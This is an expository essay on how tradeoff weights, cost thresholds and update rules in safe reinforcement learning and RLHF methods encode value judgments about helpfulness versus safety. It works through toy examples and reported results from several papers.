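# Hidden Value Judgments in Algorithms That Claim to Need No Tradeoff Parameter

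## Weights, constraints and what counts as a value judgment

A tradeoff parameter, or weight, is a number that a person sets to determine how much one goal of a machine learning system counts against another. A company that trains a chatbot wants the answers to be both useful and harmless. A bank wants a lending model to predict defaults accurately and to treat different groups of applicants alike. Beyond some point, doing better on one goal means doing worse on the other, and the weight sets how much of one to give up for the other. Finding a tolerable weight can take many training runs, and there is often no technical reason to prefer one value to another. Researchers have therefore devised methods that drop the weight or compute it during training, and software libraries supply a default when the user doesn't set one. A priority between the goals can still enter through another part of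 the method, such as a limit, a default or the rule that produces the next training step.

### Two objectives and a weight

Training adjusts a system's internal numbers, its parameters, to raise or lower a measurable quantity called an objective. For example, training may raise reward or lower error or cost. A single objective is enough to rank any two versions of a system, but two objectives may not be. If each version does better on a different task, then, as Sener and Koltun observed in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018), nobody can compare them without knowing the tasks' relative importance, and that information is usually missing.

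Designers usually set the tradeoff between objectives with a weighted sum. They multiply each objective by a weight, add the results and train on the total. *Meta-Aligner* (2026), a method for language models with objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness, uses the standard form, in which no weight is negative, the weights add up to 1, and each weight represents the relative importance of its objective.

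A toy example shows what the weight does. Suppose a system has one adjustable setting, a caution level x between 0 and 1. At x = 0 it answers every request, and at x = 1 it refuses any request that could conceivably do harm. Raising x reduces helpfulness by more with each step, so let the lost helpfulness be A = x². Lowering x increases risk by more with each step, so let the risk be B = (1 − x)². Lower is better for both A and B, but no value of x makes both zero.

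Now put weight w on A and weight 1 − w on B. The total to minimize is

wx² + (1 − w)(1 − x)².

Its slope is 2wx − 2(1 − w)(1 − x). At the lowest point the slope is zero, which means wx = (1 − w)(1 − x). Multiplying out the right-hand side gives 1 − x − w + wx, the wx terms cancel, and what remains is x = 1 − w. (The slope increases steadily with x, so this point is a minimum and not a maximum.)

| Weight w on lost helpfulness | Best caution level x | Lost helpfulness A | Risk B |
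|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

As w falls from 1 to 0, the best x rises from 0 to 1. Every caution level is therefore optimal for some weight, and the algebra gives no reason to prefer one. Choosing the midpoint, which looks neutral, means treating a unit of lost helpfulness as exactly as bad as a unit of risk. The formula can also be used to infer a weight from a caution level. If a system ends its training at x = 0.7, its implied weight is 0.3, whatever procedure was used to train it.

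### Pareto-optimal and Pareto-stationary points

Some outcomes can be compared without weighting the objectives. One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome dominates it, which means that no objective can improve unless another gets worse. The set of all Pareto-optimal outcomes is called the Pareto front.

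In the caution example, every x from 0 to 1 is Pareto-optimal, because a move in either direction makes A or B worse. If x could go above 1, Pareto-optimality would rule out x = 1.2, where the lost helpfulness is 1.44 and the risk is 0.04, because both are lower at x = 1, where they are 1 and 0. But it doesn't determine the choice between x = 0.2 and x = 0.8, because switching from either one to the other makes A or B worse.

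Nobody can find the front by algebra for a system with millions of parameters, so training moves in small steps instead. For each parameter, the computer works out how fast an objective changes when that parameter changes slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient, and a small step against it lowers the objective. Two objectives have two gradients, which can point in opposite directions. At x = 0.3, the slope of A is 0.6 and the slope of B is −1.4, so a slightly smaller x would reduce the lost helpfulness and a slightly larger x would reduce the risk. No small step reduces both, and a point with this property is called Pareto-stationary.

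Every Pareto-optimal point is Pareto-stationary, but the converse is not true, because a gradient describes only a point's immediate surroundings and a version of the system that is better in every respect may lie further away. According to *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), researchers commonly look for Pareto-stationary points because Pareto-optimal ones are so hard to identify in practice. The two sets coincide in the caution example, but a neural network's training run can stop at a point where no small step helps everyone, even though better compromises exist elsewhere.

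### Limits in place of weights

A designer can also take one objective out of the sum and turn it into a constraint by setting a numerical limit on it, called a threshold. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) describes an optimization problem as having a decision variable (the thing to choose), an objective to maximize or minimize, and constraints that restrict the choice. Some constraints reflect a scarcity, such as a limited budget. Others hold the decision to an ethical or social standard. The paper calls these values-driven constraints and names fairness as a particularly common one.

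Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should use constraints wherever a requirement is non-negotiable. A threshold is in the same units as the quantity it limits, so anyone can check whether the system meets it, and relaxing it visibly changes the problem. A weight has no meaning by itself, and a developer who lowers one may relax a requirement while appearing to do routine tuning. They accept that weights may be better when a quantity is a soft preference or one goal among several.

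Weights and thresholds are sometimes equivalent. If the objectives are convex, which means roughly bowl-shaped, the best outcome under a threshold is generally also the best outcome of some weighted sum. The caution example is convex, but most deep learning problems are not, and Ramirez and colleagues give a small example where the equivalence fails. The task is to minimize cos x, with x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x below a limit. The best x under this constraint is the one where sin x just reaches the limit. The weighted version minimizes cos x plus c times sin x. For any c below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is far above the limit. For any c above 1, it jumps to x = 0, where sin x is well below the limit but cos x is at its largest. The compromises in between are all Pareto-optimal, but they have no implied weight, at least in a plain weighted sum, because no value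 of c selects them.

The most direct way to train under a constraint uses a weight that changes during training, called the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty per unit for exceeding the threshold. It typically starts at zero. After each step, the training procedure raises it in proportion to the overshoot, or lowers it (never below zero) if the system is within the threshold. Ramirez and colleagues show that each parameter update is then an ordinary step on a weighted sum, with the current multiplier as the weight. They describe the tradeoff as "learned during optimization rather than chosen by hand", which is a fair description of the multiplier, but the threshold that drives it still comes from a person.

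### Where the problem arises

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives rewards, and training shifts its policy, the rule that turns situations into actions, towards whatever earns more reward over time. Safe reinforcement learning adds one or more costs, for instance for collisions. *CRPO* (Xu, Lang and Lan, 2021) states the problem in its usual form: maximize the expected total reward while keeping the expected total of each cost at or below a fixed limit. Because the limit applies to the expected total, a policy can satisfy it on average and still exceed it on particular occasions. Many methods estimate future reward and future cost separately and combine them with a multiplier. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the multiplier grows when the policy exceeds its cost limit, so that unsafe behaviour is penalized more heavily.

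A classifier sorts cases into categories, such as applicants who will and will not repay a loan. Fair classification aims to sort accurately while keeping some difference between groups small. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) pairs accuracy with the gap in demographic parity, which is the difference between groups in how often the classifier gives a favourable answer. Each value of a tradeoff parameter yields one classifier, and together the classifiers trace a curve whose steepness depends on the data. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) treats the conflict between fairness and accuracy as nearly universal but reports exceptions, including data with equal numbers of positive and negative outcomes, where greater accuracy brought greater fairness. Where the two conflict, the data do not determine how much weight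 each should get. *Decision-centric fairness* (2025) tested each method with twenty weights, from 0 to 0.95, because tuning the weight objectively "is often not possible".

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to make a language model behave as people would like. First, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model whose scores predict which answer people prefer. The usual formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability, so an answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of comparisons. Developers then train the language model to maximize its score minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model, which is an earlier version of the language model. A coefficient, β, sets the size of that penalty, so β is a tradeoff parameter even when there is only one reward.

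An algorithm often has more than one objective. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, give the example of someone who asks how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organized answer is more helpful than a refusal but less safe. They had crowdworkers rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings. The crowdworkers therefore don't have to weigh help against harm in each comparison, but the weighing still has to happen later, when training combines the two scores.

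### Removing the weight, automating it or leaving it alone

Claims to need no tradeoff parameter come in three kinds, and they call for different scrutiny.

Some methods remove the weight. Xu and colleagues avoid a multiplier by alternating between steps that raise reward and steps that cut a cost. Sener and Koltun use an older procedure, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, which looks for a direction that improves every objective and stops when it finds none. It takes no input about how much each objective matters. Li and colleagues apply a modified version to helpfulness and harmlessness in language models. They consider the original's lack of weights a defect, because the algorithm returns a single solution regardless of the decision-maker's preferences. They therefore include a second variant, in which the user supplies a positive weight for each objective, with the weights adding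 up to 1.

*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that helpfulness and harmlessness have "no natural scalarization", meaning no obvious formula that turns the two into one number. It proposes maximizing a primary objective while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds. A developer who uses this method chooses the primary objective and the thresholds instead of a weight.

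Other methods keep a weight and compute it. In *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the baseline penalizes energy use with a fixed weight. The new method replaces that weight with a multiplier that rises when measured power exceeds a budget and falls when power is below it. The multiplier settles at a different value for each vehicle and task, but the engineer chooses the budget. Dai and colleagues also say their multiplier "dynamically adjusts the balance between the two objectives", but they introduce a hyperparameter, d, which training does not change, to control how probable harmful answers are.

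Automatic weights need not respond to a threshold. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) recomputes the weights for every batch of training examples from the spread of the scores. It divides each reward's standard deviation by its mean, and each reward's weight is its share of the total. If the scores for every reward are nearly uniform across the batch, the method uses equal weights. The rule favours rewards with more varied scores because the model can learn little from a reward on which all the answers score alike. In one run on the use of software tools, the reward for correct tool calls levelled off after 25 to 30 steps while the reward for correct formatting was still climbing. A rule of this kind then shifts weight towards formatting because the formatting scores vary more, regardless of how much formatting matters. He and colleagues make this distinction explicit, and have practitioners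 express their priorities through a second set of fixed weights, which multiply the automatic ones.

Automation seems to help, within limits. With SAW, a small model's accuracy on a tool-calling benchmark rose from 32.55% to 33.53% in one comparison, and by less in others. The two schemes in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) consistently beat fixed weights across several models and datasets, but the gains were small for two models whose shorter answers were less accurate. The paper's explanation is that these models may have had little room left to improve or too little capacity. Whatever the cause, the gains were smallest where the objectives conflicted most, which is also where the choice of priority matters most.

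A third group of users never sets the weight. TRL is a software library for training language models with reinforcement learning. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, if a user supplies several reward functions and no weights, the GRPO trainer assigns each function a weight of 1.0. By default, the trainer also adds the rewards before rescaling the sum and sets β to 0.0, so there is no penalty for drifting from the reference model. The documentation does not claim that these defaults are neutral.

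The published claims are only about reducing the work of tuning. Xu and colleagues say that methods without multipliers need less of it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) says its method avoids "significant hyperparameter tuning", and *ξ-DPO* (2026) keeps one hyperparameter but sets its value from the distribution of the data. The saving can be considerable. Ramirez and colleagues describe a network that had to end up with at least half of its parameters at zero. Finding a weight that produced this took seven training runs. A constrained method can do it in one, but someone still has to choose the requirement of one-half.

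### When a choice is value-laden

Laufer and colleagues write that specifying an objective "immediately invokes values judgements", since someone has to decide what to count and how the goals compare. The phrase "value judgment" suggests a person who considers what matters and comes to a view. That describes a safety team arguing over a threshold better than it describes the 1.0 in a configuration file, which may have been set without any debate.

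A definition from the philosophy of science covers both. A choice is contingent if someone with the same evidence, methods and equipment could reasonably have chosen differently. A contingent choice is value-laden if the reasonable options differ in their potential effects on things people care about.

Under the definition given here, a choice can be value-laden even if nobody had values in mind, because only its effects count. Philosophers also call a choice value-laden when values consciously motivated it, when values would justify it, or when values influenced it less visibly, such as through an unnoticed bias or the structure of an institution. A choice can be value-laden in one of these senses without being so in the others. Suppose two developers build the cautious system from the toy example. One thinks hard about danger and sets w = 0.2, which gives a risk of 0.04. The other keeps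 the software's default of w = 0.5, which gives a risk of 0.25 and a much more helpful system. Both developers have made a value-laden choice, because both settings affect how risky and how helpful the system is.

An algorithm or a trained model can also be value-laden in a derived sense, if a different design choice would have changed its effects on what people value. This is a weaker claim than saying that the artifact contains values, a thesis that *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) describes as more controversial.

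Many choices fall outside this definition. For example, a developer could find the best caution level by algebra, as above, or by gradient descent with many small steps. Either would be reasonable, so the choice is contingent, but both methods give x = 1 − w for a given w, so the choice leaves no user better or worse off.

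## Thresholds: how a limit on one objective sets a price on the other

In the earlier system with one caution level x, the lost helpfulness is A = x² and the risk is B = (1 − x)². This time, the developer sets no weight and asks for the smallest loss of helpfulness that keeps the risk at or below a limit d between 0 and 1.

The risk stays within the limit when 1 − x is at most √d, so x must be at least 1 − √d. More caution than that would reduce helpfulness without being needed to meet the limit, so the best level is x = 1 − √d, where the risk equals the limit.

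The Lagrange multiplier, λ, is the penalty per unit of risk that would lead a system without a limit to the same x. With that penalty, the total to minimize is

x² + λ((1 − x)² − d).

Its slope is 2x − 2λ(1 − x), which is zero when λ = x/(1 − x). Substituting x = 1 − √d gives λ = (1 − √d)/√d. A limit of d = 0.25 gives λ = 1, and a limit of d = 0.04 gives λ = 4.

| Limit d on risk | Best caution level x | Lost helpfulness A | Price λ | Implied weight w on A |
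|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.64 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 9 | 0.1 |

The last column connects the limit to the earlier weighted sum, which put w on A and 1 − w on B. Only the ratio of the weights, (1 − w)/w, affects the outcome, and it equals λ when w = √d.

The price λ is also the rate at which helpfulness is lost as the limit tightens. The smallest possible loss of helpfulness under a limit d is (1 − √d)², and its slope with respect to d is −λ. Tightening the limit from 0.25 to 0.24 raises the loss by about 0.010, while tightening it from 0.04 to 0.03 raises it by about 0.044.

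The developer who sets the limit at 0.25 may never see the price, because it depends on both curves as well as the limit. If caution reduced helpfulness three times as much, so that A were 3x², the same limit would still give x = 0.5, but the price would be 3. Copying a limit from one task to another can keep the risk the same but change the price a great deal.

### When a limit and a weight pick the same outcome

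In the caution example, which is convex, every limit on risk has a matching penalty except d = 0. Only x = 1 has no risk, and no finite penalty makes the system choose it, because each further step removes less risk as x approaches 1. Mathematicians exclude this case by requiring that some outcome fall strictly below the limit.

The textbook form of reinforcement learning has the same property. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) describes a policy by how often it reaches each situation and takes each action there. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so the problem is linear even when the policy is complicated. The paper proves that if some policy stays strictly within every limit, the problem with limits and the version with prices have the same optimal value, a property called strong duality.

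Equal value doesn't guarantee the same policy. Suppose a delivery robot has a fast route, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 40, and a slow route, with a reward of 4 and a cost of 10. If the expected cost may not exceed 25, the best policy takes each route half the time and earns 7 on average. The price is (10 − 4)/(40 − 10), or 0.2 of reward per unit of cost. At that price each route is worth 2, so the even mixture scores no higher on the weighted sum than taking the fast route every time. Any limit between 10 and 40 implies the same price, so the price alone doesn't determine the limit.

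On a non-convex front, a limit can reach compromises that a plain weighted sum misses, and it still sets a price, in the sense of the rate at which one objective improves as the limit on the other is loosened. In the example from Ramirez and colleagues, which minimizes cos x under a limit on sin x, loosening the limit slightly at x = π/4 lowers the objective by the same amount, so the price is 1. But using 1 as a weight sends x to one end of its range. The limit therefore gives a developer more outcomes to choose from than the weight does, which makes her choice of number matter more.

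Prices are even harder to interpret when there are several limits. In the caution example, the developer could also limit a second harm, measured as 1 − x. If the limits are 0.04 on B and 0.5 on the second harm, the first forces x up to 0.8 and the second has no effect, so the second limit's price is zero even if the developer considers that harm important. If the developer then lowers the second limit to 0.2, each limit forces x up to 0.8, and many pairs of prices fit that outcome, including 4 and 0, 0 and 1.6, and 2 and 0.8. The outcome therefore can't settle how much each harm counts.

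### What a cost limit counts

In safe reinforcement learning, someone has to decide what counts toward a cost before anyone can limit it. In *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots to push a box to a goal while avoiding obstacles in Safety Gym, a set of benchmark tasks. Their cost is the number of time steps per episode in which the robot violates a safety constraint. By this count, brushing against an obstacle for ten steps is ten times as bad as hitting it hard for one.

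*Meta SAC-Lag* (Honari, Soufi Enayati et al., 2024) ends an episode at the first violation and puts the limit on an estimate of how likely the robot is to fail. It merges all constraints into a single signal, so when the robot arm pours coffee, a spill counts the same as a collision. The estimate also gives less weight to later failures. In the simulated tasks, each further step multiplies the weight by 0.6, so a failure five steps away counts for about 8% of an immediate one. A limit of 0.5 on this estimate has no obvious translation into accidents per hour, so a reader who sees only the 0.5 can't tell how safe the robot has to be.

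Setting a limit also means choosing which occasions it covers. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Günster, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes three forms. A hard constraint must hold at every step, a chance constraint caps the probability of a violation at each step, and a cumulative constraint limits the expected total cost. For the delivery robot, a limit of 25 on the expected total permits a policy in which half the trips have a cost of 40. Applying the same limit to each trip would give people on the fast route much more protection, because the robot could never go that way, but its average reward would fall from 7 to 4.

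Günster and colleagues argue that limiting the expected total cost can fail to ensure safety when costs are usually low but occasionally very high. Their method limits the average cost in the worst part of the distribution, which requires another number to set how large that part is. They note that no method can enforce hard constraints in an environment with random events, so a developer has to tolerate some probability of harm whichever kind of limit they choose.

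Benchmarks turn particular limits into conventions. Yang and colleagues report that earlier work on Safety Gym used a cost limit of 25, but don't say why. In a 1,000-step episode, that limit would allow violations on 2.5% of steps on average. When they set the limit to 0 instead, methods based on Lagrange multipliers did much worse and couldn't earn a reasonable reward. They attribute this to unstable training. The limit of 0 may also contribute. The number of violations can't be negative, so a multiplier that falls only when the cost is below the limit can never fall. Whatever the cause, a ranking of methods at a limit of 25 is weak evidence of how they would rank at 0.

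Yang and colleagues' method succeeds in more than half of attempts on two difficult pushing tasks, about 20 times the rate of the strongest alternatives with similar safety. It does this by leaving obstacle avoidance to a planner, which computes a safe path to each intermediate goal. The reinforcement learning then only has to maximize reward and needs no cost limit. But the planner requires a minimum distance from obstacles, and that distance is a threshold too. A larger distance would leave more margin for error but could close off narrow routes.

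Researchers also tune cost limits, much as others tune weights. Honari and colleagues tuned the limit separately for each task in two of their comparison methods, arriving at values from 0.4 to 0.6. Günster and colleagues write that their threshold trades off violations against exploration and needs "further engineering". A limit that someone selects because training goes well under it is a weight in different units and does not measure how much failure anyone finds acceptable.

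### Limits that an algorithm estimates or learns

Günster and colleagues try to reduce this tuning by adjusting the threshold automatically. After each episode, their method lowers the threshold if the robot's cost exceeded an accepted budget and raises it if the cost was under budget. The developer no longer has to guess a good threshold for an imperfect neural network, but she still has to choose the budget, which determines how much cost the robot may incur.

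Zuo and He go further and treat the limit as unknown. Their motivating examples include a self-driving car that enters a country with different traffic laws and a trial of a new drug whose safe dose nobody knows yet. In their model, the agent receives noisy readings of the limit as it acts and averages the recent ones. It places a margin of error around this average, and four times as many readings halve the margin.

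The constraint in their paper requires a safety score to reach at least the threshold. A pessimistic agent adds the margin to its estimate of the threshold, and so demands more safety than the readings suggest. An optimistic agent subtracts the margin, which leaves more room to explore and earn reward. With high probability, the true threshold lies between these two values. Zuo and He prove that, over T episodes, the total reward lost and the total violation both grow roughly in proportion to √T, so their averages per episode shrink towards zero. They also find that stricter enforcement reduces violations but can lose more reward during learning. Choosing between the pessimistic and optimistic versions therefore decides who bears the losses from not knowing the threshold, and the choice matters less as data accumulates.

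The traffic example suits this approach better than the drug example. A legislature has set the speed limit before the car arrives, so the car only has to learn it. Observation can show how often a dose of a new drug causes nausea or liver damage, but it can't supply the limit until someone has decided how much of either is tolerable.

Meta SAC-Lag, the algorithm of Honari and colleagues, learns the limit from the robot's performance. It has two levels. The inner level updates the policy and the Lagrange multiplier under the current limit, as other methods do. The outer level then works out how a small change in the limit would have altered the updated policy, and moves the limit in the direction that increases

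(multiplier × expected cost) − expected reward.

The paper's rationale is that the limit should reflect the policy's worst case. This outer formula adds cost and reward, with the multiplier as the rate of exchange, so it is itself the kind of weighted sum that the limit was supposed to replace.

The multiplier also needs a starting value. Meta SAC-Lag begins every task with a limit of 1, but its starting multiplier is 10 for two tasks, 100 for two others and 1,000 for the fifth. Honari and colleagues took these values from the tuned version of a simpler algorithm, SACv2-Lag, which has a fixed limit. The method removes the need to tune the limit but still starts from hand-tuned multipliers that vary a hundredfold between tasks.

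The results are mixed in a way that calls for judgment:

| Simulated task | SACv2-Lag, fixed limit: reward | Violation rate | Meta SAC-Lag, learned limit: reward | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walking | 956.11 | 0.42 | 812.90 | 0.49 |
| Closing a drawer | 2.19 | 0.69 | 63.13 | 0.20 |
| Driving in a circle | 11.65 | 0.10 | 13.79 | 0.31 |
| Pushing a box without toppling it | −6.6 | 0.66 | 7.49 | 0.004 |
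| Rotating an egg | 128.66 | 0.21 | 115.44 | 0.11 |

The learned limit was better on both reward and violation rate for the drawer and the box, and worse on both for the humanoid. On the driving task it produced more reward but three times the violation rate, and on the egg task it produced less reward but about half the violation rate. Whether either of these last two results is an improvement depends on how much reward one would give up to avoid a violation.

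Honari and colleagues also tried another outer formula, which multiplies the estimates of reward and failure together and doesn't use the multiplier. It did worse than the first formula on both measures in four tasks and better on both in the driving task. The choice between the formulas changed how often the robots failed, so it is value-laden by the definition given earlier, although the paper treats it as a question of algorithm design.

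### Cutoffs in language-model training

Developers of language models often apply thresholds to reward model scores. Meta used a simple version for the Llama 2 chat models, released in 2023. It trained one reward model for safety and one for helpfulness, each with scores between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning used only the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe answer, or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it used only the helpfulness score.

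For an untagged prompt, this rule sets the price of safety, measured in helpfulness, at zero above the 0.15 cutoff and makes it unlimited below. A safer answer earns no extra reward above the cutoff, and a more helpful one earns none below it. When two answers fall on opposite sides, which one gets the higher reward depends on how the two scales happen to line up. An answer with a safety score of 0.14 receives a reward of 0.14, while a perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.05 receives 0.05, so training would favour the first.

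On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but 45% of the unsafe answers scored above that cutoff. A higher cutoff would catch more unsafe answers but also flag more safe ones. The cutoff therefore determines how many false alarms Meta accepts for each unsafe answer it catches.

Safe RLHF, the method of Dai and colleagues, sets its safety threshold at a cost of zero, and crowdworkers' labels determine where zero lies. The crowdworkers mark an answer as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, which include child abuse and terrorism, but also lying, adult content and "controversial topics, politics". The cost model learns from separate rankings that some answers are more harmful than others, and from the labels to score unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below. The training formula ties each score to the probability that a crowdworker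 would mark the answer as unsafe, which is 50% at a cost of 0 and about 5% at a cost of −3. Removing one category from the list would shift the zero line for every answer in that category without changing any number in the algorithm.

Dai and colleagues start by requiring every answer to have a cost of at most zero. Training can't readily guarantee that, so they limit the average cost instead, using the hyperparameter d to set the threshold. The threshold was 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the other two. Even an average of −3 can include a harmful answer. If nine answers are at −4 and one is at +6, they average −3, but by the same conversion the one at +6 is almost certainly harmful. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) identifies "safety compensation" as a pitfall of limiting expected harmfulness this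 way.

The same thing can happen between kinds of harm. *Cat-DPO* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods that reduce safety to one score produce models that look safe on average but remain relatively unsafe in a minority of harm categories. It proposes a separate constraint for each category. This protects the neglected categories better, but it also makes the choice of categories matter more, because each one now has its own limit.

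*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses a different weakness: a model may appear to satisfy the cost limit by luck. After training, the method tests whether the model meets the limit with a margin for statistical error, and a proof shows that the probability of returning an unsafe model stays below a user-specified level. The user must now choose both the limit and the acceptable chance of exceeding it, though the second is easier to interpret.

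There is good evidence that a threshold enforced by a multiplier that changes during training can work better than a fixed weight. Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one objective but worsened the other, and even the moderate weights, 1 and 2, improved the model less than Safe RLHF did. Over the three rounds of Safe RLHF, which also added new prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. These results aren't evidence that the method can choose the balance without human judgment, and Dai and colleagues don't claim they are. They write that the method "allows a subjective adjustment in the training phase". A later proposal, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), goes back to a fixed penalty.

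Some methods use neither a cost model nor a multiplier. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. In its data, people have marked which answer in each pair is more helpful and whether each answer is safe. If the more helpful answer is safe, the method leaves the pair unchanged. If only the less helpful answer is safe, it reverses the preference so that training favours the safe answer. If both are unsafe, it discards the pair.

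These steps follow from an extreme assumption, that no amount of helpfulness can make up for an unsafe label. Kim and colleagues give every unsafe answer a reward of minus infinity, and prove that training on the altered pairs is equivalent to training with that reward. A detailed medical answer that a crowdworker marks as slightly risky therefore loses to a safe answer that is no use to anyone. Because pairs with two unsafe answers are discarded, the model learns nothing from them about which answer is worse. The method still has a threshold, the line between safe and unsafe labels, and whoever wrote the labelling instructions decided where it falls.

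*BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a finite penalty, C, from the helpfulness reward of any unsafe answer. If an unsafe answer earns 5 for helpfulness and a safe one earns 3, the unsafe answer still wins by 4 to 3 when C is 1, but loses when C is above 2. Because the gap in helpfulness is always finite, a large enough C reverses every such pair, which is what flipping does. *BSO* also shows that SafeDPO is a special case of its method, in which C corresponds to SafeDPO's optional margin for pushing safe and unsafe answers further apart.

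They then tried eight values of C, from 5 to 50, on a model with half a billion parameters. With low values, the model stayed helpful but became only slightly safer. The best balance came at 30. From 40 upwards, the model lost helpfulness and became no safer. Rejecting these high values takes no view about priorities, since 30 did better, but preferring 30 to 5 does take one, because 5 kept more helpfulness. Very large values of C make training unstable, so the practical version first flips and discards pairs as SafeDPO does, then applies a moderate C to what is left. In that version, 30 isn't a straightforward rate of exchange between help and harm, because C adds pressure to a rule that already gives safety absolute priority within each pair.

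Kim and colleagues prove that their margin doesn't change which models are optimal. The proof applies to the end point of ideal training, where unsafe answers have zero probability and extra pressure against them makes no difference. Real training stops earlier, and the results from BSO suggest that the size of the margin then matters a good deal.

Giving safety strict priority leads to more refusals. In presentation slides, Kim and colleagues say that strict safety comes "at the cost of conservativeness". *Suan* (Cherednichenko and Klypa, 2026) compared several methods across eight families of open models and found that SafeDPO was among the most harmless but also refused more innocent requests and gave lower-quality answers. Plain DPO, which flips no pairs, had the same problems, so strict priority can't be the whole explanation. Part of the cause may be that training with either method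 can make even the preferred answers less likely, which is a known side effect.

### Limits as duties

A developer who sets a limit may object that she meant only that the risk must not exceed 0.04, not that four units of helpfulness are worth one unit of risk. In her view, the price of 4 is only the rate at which tightening the limit happens to reduce helpfulness.

The objection has merit, because a limit and a weight respond differently when circumstances change. Setting d = 0.25 and weighting A and B equally both give x = 0.5 and a risk of 0.25. Suppose caution now adds three times as much to A, so that A is 3x². Under the limit, x stays at 0.5 and the price rises to 3. Under equal weights, x drops to 0.25 and the risk rises to about 0.56. A fixed weight lets the system take more risk whenever caution adds more to A. Someone who believes that other people have a right not to face more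 than a certain risk will want a rule that forbids this, which a single fixed weight can't express.

Kim and colleagues defend hard limits on similar grounds, arguing that in safety-critical applications even small violations may carry significant risks. Ramirez and colleagues recommend constraints for non-negotiable requirements, and a legal limit is a good example. A driver who keeps to a speed limit isn't weighing a saved minute against the danger to pedestrians, and a court wouldn't accept that calculation as a defence for speeding.

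But few of the thresholds described above work like duties. A duty not to injure people applies on every occasion, while most cost limits in safe reinforcement learning apply to an average. Safe RLHF started with a requirement on every answer but dropped it because it was hard to train with. A duty also isn't adjusted to improve training, whereas Honari and colleagues tuned their baseline limits for each task. SafeDPO comes closest in form because it aims to give every unsafe answer a probability of zero, but it counts as unsafe whatever the crowdworkers labelled that way, including political controversy.

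Even an absolute duty can leave some people worse off, and the price set by the limit shows by how much. If a limit of 0.04 reduces helpfulness by 0.64, the people who go without help may reasonably ask why the limit isn't 0.25. "The law requires it" is a good answer where a law sets the number. The developer still has to translate the law into a quantity that a computer can count, and decide whether an average below the legal limit is enough.

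## Update rules that switch between reward and safety

A cost limit determines which policies are acceptable at the end of training. Most training runs start far from such a policy, and the update rule determines whether each step targets reward, safety or both. CRPO, Xu and colleagues' method without a Lagrange multiplier, has one of the simplest rules.

### CRPO line by line

In each round of CRPO, the computer estimates the reward and the costs that follow from each action under the current policy. It averages the estimates for each cost over a sample of situations and compares each average with the limit d plus a tolerance η. If every average is at or below d + η, it takes one step that raises reward and ignores cost. Otherwise, it takes one step that lowers a cost that is too high and ignores reward. If several costs are too high, it may "choose any" of them. After a fixed number of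 rounds, the method returns one of the policies that passed the check.

As before, the limit d determines how much reward is given up for each further reduction in cost, and η lowers that amount. A policy whose cost is between d and d + η breaks the limit, but CRPO treats it as safe and updates it to increase reward. To prove that the method converges, Xu and colleagues tie η to the length of training, so that quadrupling the number of rounds halves it. The violation that a developer accepts then depends partly on how much computation she can run. In their experiments, they fixed η at 0.5.

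The freedom to choose any violated cost matters when the costs fall on different people. Suppose a delivery robot is 10 units over its limit for near misses with pedestrians and 10 units over its limit for damaged parcels. Each step reduces the chosen cost by one unit and doesn't change the other, so meeting both limits takes 20 steps in any order. If the algorithm reduces near misses first, the excess before each step adds up to 55 for near misses and 155 for parcels. If it reduces parcel damage first, these totals swap, and if it alternates, starting with near misses, they are 100 and 110. The two totals add up to 210 in every order. The convergence proof covers every order, so the choice could depend on how a programmer happened to list the costs.

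### CRPO in the caution example

In the caution example, let the risk limit be d = 0.04 and the tolerance be η = 0.01. CRPO then switches between reward and safety steps at a risk of 0.05, where x = 1 − √0.05, or about 0.776. The implied weight on risk is x/(1 − x), which is about 3.5, compared with 4 at the limit. The same tolerance matters more when the limit is tighter. With d = 0.01, it lowers the weight from 9 to about 6.1.

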